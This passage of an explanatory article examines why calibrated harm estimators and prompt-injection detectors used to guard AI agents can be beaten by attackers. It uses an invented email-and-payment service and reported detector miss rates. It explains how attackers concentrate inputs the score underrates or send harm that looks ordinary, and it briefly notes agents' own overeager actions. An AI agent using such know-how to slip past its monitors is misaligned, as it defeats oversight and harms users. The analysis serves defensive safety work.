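# Attackers who exploit confidently low harm scores in AI agent safeguards

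## What a harm estimator does and what its calibration means

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that carry out tasks by running commands, filling in forms, sending messages and moving money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a second model, called a harm estimator, that gives each proposed action, or each input the agent is about to read, a probability of harm. The service blocks or reviews anything that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest through. Developers can compare the scores with how often harm actually followed, and they call the estimator calibrated if the two agree. But this agreement holds only for the kind of traffic they checked. An attacker can send a different kind, made up of harmful inputs that the estimator scores as safe.

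### From a proposed action to a decision

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a safeguard for agents that operate a phone. The agent looks at the screen and proposes one small step, such as a tap, a swipe or some typed text. An estimator called the Guardian takes in the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed step, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is low enough, the phone executes the step. Otherwise the step goes to another model, which recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent think again. The safeguard leaves the agent itself unchanged. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the same kind of safeguard for far more capable agents, with a stricter threshold when the harm estimate is uncertain.

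Some widely used products already check actions this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode where a classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and other risky calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that mode as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier answers yes or no, with a quick filter first and slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. Because it gives only a decision, there is no score to calibrate.

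Where there is a score, it can arise in several ways. A guard model (a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe) produces words, not probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, recover a probability from the raw values $z$ that the model assigns to the two label words:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

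One study left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. *NEXUS* (2026) fits a logistic regression to nine features of an agent's plan, including its length and whether any step deletes data. It then adjusts the output with two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, to bring it closer to the observed rate of unsafe plans.

A correction like this is usually necessary because training often deliberately distorts the scores. Unsafe actions are rare, so Feng and colleagues give each harmful training example a weight $\omega$ greater than 1. For an action whose true harm probability is $p$, the score that minimises this weighted loss is $\omega p/(\omega p + 1 - p)$. With $\omega = 10$, an action with a true risk of 1 percent gets a score of about 9 percent. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold on held-out data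 rather than treating the raw score as a probability.

The examples from here on use an invented agent service that handles email and payments for its customers. Each month 10 million of its actions score below the threshold and go through, and 100 of those turn out to be harmful, which is 1 in 100,000. The base rate, the harmful share of all traffic, also counts the actions that the service blocks, so it will be somewhat higher if the estimator does better than chance. But only the actions that go through do damage, so the operator would quote 1 in 100,000.

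### What calibration promises

An estimator is calibrated on a stated distribution of inputs if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{score} = v) = v.$$

If a harm estimator is calibrated on a stated distribution, two in a hundred of the actions it scores at 0.02 should turn out harmful. This may not hold on a different distribution, and the same is true of any error rate. When the safety organisation Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 7 percent of them after improvements, and Anthropic warns against taking that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

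An estimator can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose the estimator in the running example gave all 10 million passed actions a score of 0.00001. Exactly 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, so the estimator would be perfectly calibrated on this traffic. It would also be useless, because no threshold could separate the 100 harmful actions from the 9,999,900 harmless ones when they all have the same score.

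The constant estimator lacks discrimination, the ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. It is 0.5 for the constant estimator and 1 for a perfect ranking. An estimator can also rank inputs well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score of a calibrated estimator preserves the ranking but ruins the calibration.

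An estimator that ranks inputs well overall may still perform poorly near the threshold. Services keep their false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that they block, very low. Even at 0.4 percent, the rate that Anthropic reports for its full classifier on ordinary internal traffic, a service handling 10 million harmless actions a month would block 40,000 of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and scores 99.8 percent of cases at 0 or 1. That left hardly any scores in between at which to set a threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it catches.

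A third property, pointwise correctness, requires each input's score to equal its true probability of harm. People often assume that a calibrated score has this property. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, trace this confusion through the machine-learning literature and give a medical example. Among people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60 percent risk of cancer, 60 percent have it, but the group may be made up of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 percent do. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the same point with coins. A calibrated predictor can give heads a probability of 50 percent because it recognises a fair coin or because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Any such probability describes a group of cases that someone treats as alike. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*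 (2024) relates this to the old reference class problem in statistics; for calibration, the group is all the inputs to which the estimator gives the same score.

The payment service's 10 million passed actions, all scored 0.00001, might include 1,000 payment requests of one unusual form, each with a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm, while the other 9,999,000 carry no risk. The expected number of harmful actions is still 100 and the scores are still perfectly calibrated, but the score for those 1,000 requests is too low by a factor of 10,000, which gives an attacker good reason to look for them.

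Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving unlike inputs the same score. Under squared error, it is the average of $(q - c)^2$, where $q$ is an input's true harm probability and $c$ is the mean of $q$ over all inputs with the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate part of it by dividing the inputs that share a score into regions and comparing outcomes between regions. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the data had shifted. The method gives only a lower bound because it misses variation within regions, and *Experts Don't Cheat* notes that an upper bound is hard to get. So the operator would find the 1,000 peculiar requests only by dividing the traffic in a way that separates them from the rest. Even if the operator knew the exact grouping loss, it might not cause alarm. In this example it is about one millionth, because 1,000 actions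 have little weight in an average over 10 million.

### Why harmful cases are scarce in any check

The standard summary of miscalibration has the same weakness. To compute the pooled calibration error, one sorts all inputs, harmless and harmful together, into bins by score and averages the gap between score and outcome. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, writes it for detectors of prompt injection, the attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read:

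$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of inputs in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of inputs, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the mean score in the bin, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the fraction of its inputs that are attacks. (Liu and colleagues bin the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, so their figures are not directly comparable.) Biswas proves that $m$ attacks with scores near zero can add at most $m/N$ to this sum. If all 100 harmful actions in the running example scored near zero, they would add at most 0.00001.

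Reported errors are far larger than that. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 4.3 percent for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5 percent after a simple rescaling. The rescaled error is good by the field's standards, since Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10 percent as poor, but it is 1,500 times the harm rate among the passed actions. An average error of 1.5 percentage points gives an operator almost no information about whether low-scoring actions cause harm once in 100,000 cases or once in 1,000.

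Labeling passed actions by hand doesn't help much either. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 harmful actions on average, so about nine such samples in ten would contain none. Finding 50 would take some 5 million labels. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with Claude Code, where it tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real dangerous actions. Such examples are hard to collect because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The classifier let through 17 percent of the 52, or about nine actions, and with so few cases a standard 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include any harm that nobody noticed.

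Developers therefore fall back on constructed examples. The calibration in *NEXUS* uses a synthetic benchmark of 428 cases, which leaves about 60 for fitting the remapping after the data is split. Sixty cases may be enough to show whether a score of 0.3 means about a 30 percent chance of harm on that benchmark, but they can't show whether a score near zero means a 1 in 100,000 chance on live traffic.

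### When the traffic changes

Live traffic also drifts away from the data the operator checked. Suppose the payment service signs up a few hundred accounting firms, and payments rise from a twentieth of its actions to a third. If the mix of inputs has changed but each input is still as likely to cause harm as before, this is covariate shift. The operator can correct for it by reweighting the old data with the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is in the new traffic than in the old. Feng and colleagues do this for changes of app, device, operating system and language. They estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic and cap it to keep the calculation stable. The cap seems sensible for a new phone model, but an attacker who sends almost nothing but one rare kind of input produces the very large ratios that the cap cuts off.

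Under conditional shift, the probability that the same observed input is harmful changes. An email asking the agent to pay the attached invoice to a new account may be harmless when the supplier wrote it and fraudulent when someone has taken over the supplier's mailbox. If the text and the sender's address are identical, the estimator returns the same score for both. Reweighting cannot fix this because it corrects only for changes in the mix of inputs.

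New customers and new tasks cause shifts of both kinds, but only an attacker deliberately seeks out the estimator's mistakes. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bases its comparison of safety and security on this difference. Accidental failures are fairly stable once identified, so with enough data a defender can estimate their probability and minimise the average loss. Against an adversary, the defender has to minimise the largest loss the adversary can cause, and past frequencies are a poor guide to that. A failure that ordinary use triggers once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it. In the running example, this failure would happen by accident about ten times a month, which an operator might reasonably tolerate.

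A safeguard that attackers can beat may still be useful. Qi and colleagues want evaluators to judge safeguards separately against accidents and against attacks, and a calibrated score may do well against accidents. They also concede that the two can be hard to distinguish in practice, for instance when users try to break a system out of curiosity.

### Who the attackers are and what they can see

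Two kinds of attacker might target the payment service. A malicious user holds an account and asks the agent for something harmful, such as sending fraudulent invoices. A third party has no account and plants text where the agent will read it, for example in an email to an honest customer. The user's request is then innocent, and the harm comes from the planted text. Feng and colleagues, following earlier work on computer-use agents, list both alongside a third source of harm, the model's own misbehaviour on harmless tasks. The distinction matters when interpreting a safeguard's test results. Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes, of which it had examples from internal testing, though the classifier blocks dangerous actions whatever their cause.

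Attackers also differ in how much they can see of the safeguard's decisions. If someone plants an email to trigger a payment and no money arrives, they usually cannot tell whether the estimator blocked the payment or the agent ignored the email. Other attackers can see whether an action passes, and may also see why it was blocked. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail returns a short explanation with each block so that the agent can revise its plan. Claude Code also gives the agent a reason for each denial, but it stops and turns to a human after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A user who can read the agent's transcript might learn from this feedback too.

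Finally, some attackers see the score itself. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker who can query a model may receive its confidence scores as well as its labels. NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond what its ordinary interface returns, and white-box if the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and architecture. Public detectors bring attackers closer to white-box knowledge. All three detectors that Biswas tested can be downloaded, and anyone with a copy can read its scores without sending the service any requests.

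An adaptive attacker uses whatever they can see to choose their next input. A third party who currently sees nothing can become an adaptive attacker by opening an account with the service.

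## How an attacker's choice of inputs breaks a calibrated score

An attacker can make a calibrated score wrong in two ways. The first is covariate shift, in which the attacker sends more of the inputs whose risk the score already understates. The second is conditional shift, in which the attacker sends inputs that look like ordinary ones but do more harm. An estimator can be fully robust to covariate shift and still offer no protection against conditional shift.

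### Sending more of the inputs that the score gets wrong

In the running example, the service lets through 10 million actions a month, all scored 0.00001, and 100 of them turn out harmful. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 of these actions are harmless. Call the remaining 1 in 1,000 group B, and suppose that its members turn out harmful 1 percent of the time. Group B might consist of requests to forward a long email thread to an outside address, where one thread in a hundred has a password somewhere in it. The average over all passed actions is

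$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001,$$

so the score is calibrated.

Now an attacker arranges for the agent to receive only group B requests. Each still scores 0.00001 and passes, but 1 percent of them leak a password, a thousand times the rate the score implies. This is a covariate shift because the attacker has changed only the mix of requests, and the chance that a thread contains a password doesn't depend on who asked the agent to forward it.

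An attacker who sent a random selection of ordinary requests would need about 100,000 of them for each success. With group B, about 100 are enough. (Attackers may discover such a group by trying many inputs and watching which ones work.)

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, write the risk under covariate shift as the old risk reweighted by the density ratio. For the actions that pass, let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the calibration traffic, $q(x)$ its frequency in the attacker's traffic, and $r(x)$ its probability of harm. The density ratio is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Then

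$$R_{\text{attack}} = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,r(x) \le w_{\max} \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = w_{\max}\,R_{\text{old}}.$$

The harm rate under attack is at most the largest density ratio times the ordinary harm rate. Group B makes up all of the attacker's traffic and a thousandth of ordinary traffic, so its ratio is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.00001, or 1 percent. The example reaches this bound because all the risk in ordinary traffic lies in group B, which has the largest ratio. If some of that risk lay in inputs the attacker didn't use, the harm rate under attack would be below the bound.

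Once the ratio reaches 100,000, the bound is 100 percent and rules nothing out. The same happens if the attacker sends an input that never occurs in the calibration traffic, since the ratio is then infinite.

Both frequencies in this bound refer to passed actions only. If nearly all ordinary actions pass but only a tenth of the attacker's do, the ratio among passed actions is about ten times the ratio among all actions sent. The expected harm per attempt doesn't grow by that factor, however, because nine in ten of the attacker's attempts don't pass.

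An operator who knew the harm probability of every input could compute a tighter bound. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies a model's worst performance on any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. This amounts to capping the density ratio at $1/\alpha$. The worst case is then the average risk among the riskiest fraction $\alpha$ of inputs. For the running example, this gives the following rates.

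| Largest density ratio | Old rate times the ratio | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1% |

The exact figure stops rising at 1 percent because no input in group B is riskier than that. But operators can't observe $r(x)$, only whether each action turned out harmful, so Li and colleagues fit a second model to estimate the risk from those outcomes. This is hard with only 100 harmful cases in 10 million. Suppose instead that all the harm in group B came from 200 of its 10,000 requests, each with an even chance of leaking a password. The group's average would still be 1 percent. A second model that failed to separate those 200 requests from the rest would put the worst case at 1 percent, but an attacker who found them would succeed half the time.

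### Sending harm that looks ordinary

Next, suppose an attacker takes over some customer accounts and sends 1,000 harmful requests that match ordinary ones in everything the estimator receives. All 1,000 pass. The service now has 1,100 harmful actions among 10,001,000, so the harm rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000.

The pooled calibration error hardly moves. Every passed action still has a score of 0.00001, so the error among passed actions is

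$$\left|\,0.00001 - \frac{1{,}100}{10{,}001{,}000}\,\right| \approx 0.0001.$$

The attack raises the calibration error from zero to 0.0001. Even a good guard has an error of 0.015, so an operator would have little chance of noticing this elevenfold increase in harm. On the 1,000 attacks alone, the gap between score and outcome is 0.99999.

The density-ratio bound also fails here because its derivation assumes that $r(x)$ is the same for the old traffic and the attacker's, and this attack changes $r(x)$. If the attacker's requests match the ordinary mix, the density ratio is 1 for every input, and the bound would put the attacker's success rate at 1 in 100,000, when the real rate is 100 percent.

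Counting the outcome as part of the input makes the bound valid again, but it still doesn't help. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses density ratios of this joint kind, which compare how often an input and an outcome occur together in two distributions. Harmful actions make up 1 in 100,000 of the old passed traffic and all of the attacker's, so the joint ratio has to reach at least 100,000 somewhere. At that value the bound is 100 percent.

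### Which estimator would survive

Suppose the operator replaced the estimator with one that gives every input its true harm probability. It would score group B at 0.01 and everything else at zero. With a threshold at or below 0.01, the service would block or review all of group B. With a higher threshold, group B would pass, but the operator would know to expect harm from 1 percent of its inputs. With such an estimator, any mix of inputs that score below the threshold has a harm rate below the threshold, whatever the density ratio. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group in a declared collection, gives part of this protection if the collection includes group B.

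The same estimator fails against the hijacked accounts. It correctly outputs the fraction of old requests with a given wording, amount and address that were harmful. When hijackings become more common, the correct score for the same request changes, but the estimator still outputs the old one. Wu and colleagues write that no single predictor is optimal for every target distribution. They list missing variables among the causes of such shifts, and the variable missing from the payment service's data is the sender's intent.

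Wu and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a predictor must be calibrated on groups defined by the outcome. The predictor must then equal the outcome, which is impossible when the input leaves any doubt about what will happen. An attacker who can decide whether a request does harm, without changing anything the estimator receives, effectively creates such a group, and recalibrating on old traffic cannot help.

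Whether an attack is a covariate shift or a conditional shift therefore depends on what the estimator receives. Suppose the service also tells the estimator which device the customer logged in from. If hijacked requests mostly come from unfamiliar devices, they now form a recognisable group with a high harm probability, and a correct estimator would give them high scores. If the estimator instead received only the first few lines of each request, attackers could vary the rest without affecting the score. Some intent leaves no trace in any signal, though. If a customer with an honest record of several years sends a first fraudulent invoice from their usual laptop, they look the same to the estimator as they did the week before.

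Real attackers will often combine the two shifts. An attacker who sends only group B requests succeeds 1 percent of the time, but one who also knows which threads contain passwords, and asks for only those, succeeds nearly every time. Both attacks appear in the estimator's inputs as an unusual number of requests to forward long threads.

### The error that matters is among the actions let through

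The pooled error is a poor warning sign partly because it averages over inputs on which the service's decision carries no risk. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, make this precise. System One models are fast models that return a score for a simple decision, such as whether to allow or block an input. Messoudi and Mansar split the harm rate among passed inputs into two parts:

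$$R_{\text{passed}} = \bar{s} + \bar{d}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the inputs that pass, meaning those that score below the threshold, and $\bar{d}$ is the average amount by which those scores understate the actual harm rate. Under exact calibration $\bar{d}$ is zero, so the harm rate stays below the threshold. In the group B attack, $\bar{s}$ is still 0.00001, but $\bar{d}$ rises from zero to 0.00999.

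The error pooled over all inputs can also understate the error among those that pass. In the worst case, all of the error comes from the passed inputs, and their error equals the pooled error divided by the share of traffic that passes. If a strict service let through a tenth of its traffic, a pooled error of 1.5 percentage points could mean an error of 15 percentage points among the actions it let through.

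Messoudi and Mansar tested eight System One and baseline models on moderation, agent safety and document filtering, though not every model on every dataset. On one filtering task, where the system discards irrelevant documents, further training raised the pooled error of a small open model called Kev from 5.1 percent to 16 percent. But training also made the model better at discrimination, which the pooled error doesn't measure. As a result, one threshold passed their statistical test for keeping errors among the discarded documents within 15 percent, when none had before training. At that threshold, the model discarded about half of the irrelevant documents, and 13.4 percent of what it discarded was relevant.

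Their results on a prompt-injection dataset show how badly a threshold can fail when an operator treats raw scores as probabilities. Half of the inputs were attacks. The guard model Qwen3Guard ranked the inputs well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.968. If its scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.15 would keep attacks below 15 percent of passed inputs. At that threshold, however, the guard stopped almost nothing, and 47.8 percent of passed inputs were attacks. A threshold chosen on labelled data cut that share to 13.5 percent while still accepting 93.1 percent of the harmless inputs.

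Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold, across 47 combinations of model and dataset and six limits on the error rate between 5 and 50 percent. Setting the threshold equal to the limit, as one could with a calibrated score, exceeded the limit on test data in 42 percent of the cases where they could measure it. Choosing a threshold that met the limit on a labelled sample exceeded it more often, in 51.7 percent, though usually by a smaller margin. Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only on strong statistical evidence, exceeded it in 7.8 percent. But it found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 cases, and the service would have to block everything in those cases.

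Learn Then Test needs many labelled inputs when harm is rare. Even if a labelled sample of passed inputs contains no harmful ones, it must contain at least $\log \delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ inputs to certify a harm rate of at most $\alpha$ with error probability $\delta$. At 90 percent confidence, that is 45 inputs for a limit of 5 percent and about 230,000 for a limit of 1 in 100,000. Even with all those labels, an operator would have certified only the average over ordinary traffic. If an attacker sends only group B inputs, the certificate remains correct for the old traffic, but 1 percent of the attacker's requests leak passwords. Messoudi and Mansar acknowledge that their guarantee depends on calibration and deployment data coming from the same distribution.

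### Whether attackers' limited reach caps the damage

An operator might object that real attackers lack the time and knowledge to fill their traffic with exactly the inputs that the estimator gets wrong. If their density ratio never exceeded 100, covariate shift could raise the harm rate in the running example to at most 0.1 percent.

There is some evidence that present-day attackers are unsophisticated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attacks based on a model's gradients, which require access to the model's internals, are impractical against systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using one. When Google scanned an archive of public web pages for planted instructions, it mostly found individual site authors running experiments or pranks. The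 security company Forcepoint didn't find sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

But an unsophisticated attacker can still produce a high density ratio. The ratio depends on how concentrated the attacker's traffic is, and a crude attacker who pastes the same sentence into a thousand web pages has very concentrated traffic. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains. A crude attacker doesn't know where to concentrate, which makes the worst case less likely but doesn't cap the ratio, since someone may hit on group B by luck. The intrusion-detection paper describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

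Attackers may also improve, so a cap estimated from last winter's attackers could be out of date by the time an operator relies on it. Google's count of malicious cases, from a scan that left out the major social media sites, rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers expect the scale and complexity of these attacks to grow soon.

The objection is stronger if limited reach means few attempts. An attacker who can send only 200 group B requests a month will cause about two leaks a month, however large the density ratio is, so a limit on volume caps the total expected damage. Whether two leaks a month are tolerable depends on what the passwords protect.

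The operator would need evidence for a cap on the ratio before relying on it, and past attacks alone can't supply that evidence. Gui and colleagues point out that one can estimate a density ratio with unlabelled data from the new population. The operator has no such data for a future attacker. Some guarantees under covariate shift, such as those in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), assume that the ratio is known. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem "hopeless" if the ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved.

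Even a large sample of the attacker's traffic might not be enough to verify a cap on the attacker's ratio. The relevant proofs come from differential privacy, a method of adding noise to data so that any output is almost as likely under one person's data as under another's. Its privacy parameter limits the largest density ratio between two distributions, so checking a privacy claim is much like checking such a cap. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate this parameter from samples without further assumptions. For any margin of error, there are distributions for which the estimate will very probably miss by more, because the ratio may peak at points so rare that the sample never includes them. The payment service has the same difficulty, since the inputs with the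 largest possible ratios hardly ever occur in its calibration traffic.

Gorla and colleagues show that estimation becomes possible if the densities are smooth enough, meaning that similar values have similar probabilities. But an attacker who reuses one exact template breaks that assumption. Gorla and colleagues also note that a dishonest provider could fool their estimator by lying about the smoothness. An attacker can do the same, and can also change behaviour after the operator has finished measuring.

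Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, reach a similar conclusion. They prove that samples alone cannot verify a strict cap on the ratio. Verification becomes possible if the tester has a description of the distributions and every outcome has some minimum probability $\beta$, but their method needs a number of samples that grows as $1/\beta^2$. Verification from samples alone is also possible for a weaker claim that allows a small share $\delta$ of exceptions. For the payment service, such a claim would give

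$$R_{\text{attack}} \le w_{\text{cap}}\,R_{\text{old}} + \delta,$$

because in the worst case every exception is harmful. With a cap of 100 and exceptions in 1 of 1,000 of the attacker's actions, the limit would be 0.2 percent. The difficulty of sampling from a future attacker remains.

A minimum probability for each input can also cap the density ratio without any data on attackers. Suppose the agent accepts only requests from a fixed menu, and every item makes up at least 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary passed traffic. Even an attacker who sends only one item then has a density ratio of at most 1,000, because no frequency can exceed 1. The operator can check the minimum on ordinary traffic, where each item would appear at least 10,000 times a month. In the running example, the cap guarantees a harm rate of at most 1 percent under covariate shift. It does not protect against hijacked accounts,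 since their owners' menu choices may look entirely normal.

Most agents read free text, where almost every input is unique and no useful minimum exists. The operator could sort the text into broad kinds and compute the ratio between kinds. If each kind is common, the ratio is small, but the harm probability within a kind may change when the attacker picks its worst members, which turns the covariate shift into a conditional shift. Narrower kinds make this less likely but increase the ratios. Li and colleagues leave a similar choice to the evaluator, who picks the attributes that define a group. In a drug-dosing example, they set the smallest group at 5 percent of patients, the share of the least represented racial group aged 50 or over. A defender has no comparable way to decide how small a group an attacker might target.

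Gui and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that the true density ratio rises wherever an estimated ratio rises. The operator would have to rank inputs correctly by how much attackers favour them, but could misjudge the amounts. They tested this by setting prediction intervals on white wines and applying them to red ones. Correcting with the estimated ratio alone left the intervals too narrow to reach the intended 90 percent coverage. Guarding against every shift of a given size made them extremely wide. With the added assumption, the intervals reached 90 percent without becoming much wider. But the test did not include an attacker. An attacker looking for what the operator overlooked would favour inputs that the operator ranked as unlikely targets, and the assumption would fail.

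Even without a cap on the density ratio, an operator can calculate how large a ratio the safeguard could tolerate. Li and colleagues define a certificate for this, the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss remains acceptable. If the payment service can accept a harm rate of 0.1 percent, that size is 1 percent of passed actions, which corresponds to a density ratio of 100. An attacker who sends only group B produces a ratio ten times as large.

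## How confident real detectors are when they miss attacks

Group B is an invented example, but released detectors also give very low scores to some real attacks. Biswas measured how often three prompt-injection detectors missed attacks and how they scored the ones they missed. Those scores averaged 0.01 or less, so a service that uses the score as a probability of harm would treat the missed attacks like its safest ordinary inputs. Two of the headline figures are weaker than they look. One results largely from the low thresholds and the other from the small number of attacks in the test data, but the low scores don't depend on either.

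### Three detectors on unfamiliar attacks

The detectors were Protect AI's ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. All three are small text classifiers that output a probability of attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged about 1 percent of 399 harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on every other dataset. Operators do much the same when they tune a detector on a public benchmark and then deploy it.

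Four of the datasets contain attacks. One has direct injections, which are prompts typed straight to a model, and the harmless prompts for setting the threshold came from the same collection. Another has jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. In the other two, the attack is an instruction hidden in an email or a table. It either inserts harmful content, such as a scam, or takes over the model's task without adding anything harmful in itself. A fifth dataset consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks.

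| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Missed: direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Missed: harmful content in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Missed: task takeover in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| False alarms on the harmless set | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

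Miss rates ranged from 1 percent to 97 percent. The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks they were built to catch, but all three missed more than two thirds of the task takeovers. They also missed more than half of the direct injections, so the thresholds let through many attacks even on the benchmark used to set them. Some of these rates are imprecise. The harmful-content set has only 60 attacks, so the 95 percent interval around its 21.7 percent miss rate runs from about 12 to 33 percent.

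The 1 percent false-alarm rate didn't hold for these documents either. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40 percent of the harmless emails and tables. When Biswas reset the thresholds to restore a 1 percent rate, the detectors missed 68 to 100 percent of the hidden instructions. ProtectAI-v2 could hardly have done better at any threshold. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.44 on one document set and 0.42 on the other, which means it tended to score the harmless documents higher than the attacks.

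How different an attack looks from familiar ones didn't predict whether the detectors would miss it. Biswas trained a separate classifier to tell the direct injections from each of the other three attack sets, and it did so almost perfectly in all three cases. With so little overlap, the density-ratio bound would guarantee almost nothing for any of the three, yet the detectors detected the jailbreaks well. An automated rewriter further raised the miss rates of the two larger detectors, although the rewritten attacks worked less often.

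### How much the severity figure shows

To measure how confident a detector is when it fails, Biswas defines severity as the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i).$$

Here $M$ is the set of attacks that scored below the threshold and $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector on every attack set, excluding one case with only four misses. Miss rates varied widely across the same cases, and Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they classify it as harmless with near-certainty.

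Much of this result is true by definition. A missed attack must score below the threshold $t$, so its severity always exceeds $1 - t$. At these thresholds, severity had to exceed 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.979 for the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.996 for the larger one.

Biswas acknowledges this floor and answers that the missed attacks scored well below the threshold, by a factor of 2 to 30. A factor of 2 is weak evidence, because missed attacks spread evenly between zero and the threshold would also average half the threshold. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, an even spread would give a severity of 0.998, the same as its actual severity on both document sets. The evidence for ProtectAI-v2 is better, since an even spread would give 0.986 and its actual severity was between 0.993 and 0.999.

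Severity was also near 0.99 in two earlier versions of the experiment that Biswas discarded as invalid. In one of them, many of the supposed attacks were harmless requests that a detector should score low. If severity is about 0.99 whether or not the misses are real attacks, it gives an operator little information about attacks.

A threshold of 0.004 gives 1 percent false alarms only if 99 percent of harmless prompts score below 0.004. An attack that the detector fails to recognise will probably score that low too. A well-calibrated estimator would also give missed attacks very low scores if harm were rare. In the running example, the scores are exactly calibrated and every passed action scores 0.00001, so the severity on the 100 harmful ones is 0.99999.

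### Why the pooled error stayed low

On the harmful-content set, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled calibration error of 0.062. Its attack-conditional error, which compares scores with outcomes on true attacks only, was 0.907. Every true attack has the outcome 1 and no score exceeds 1, so the gaps all have the same sign and the binned sum reduces to

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attack}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i = 1} p_i,$$

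where $N_+$ is the number of attacks and $y_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. The average attack therefore scored 0.093. This figure involves no threshold, so the objection to severity doesn't apply to it.

An operator who took the scores at face value and blocked anything at 0.5 or above would have missed at least 49 of the 60 attacks. Their scores added up to about 5.6, so at most 11 of them can have reached 0.5. The threshold of 0.004 missed only 13 attacks, but it raised false alarms on 14.5 percent of the harmless documents.

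Biswas's dilution result explains how the pooled error can stay low. Multiplying the gap in a bin by the number of inputs in it gives the absolute value of a sum over those inputs, so the pooled error can be written as

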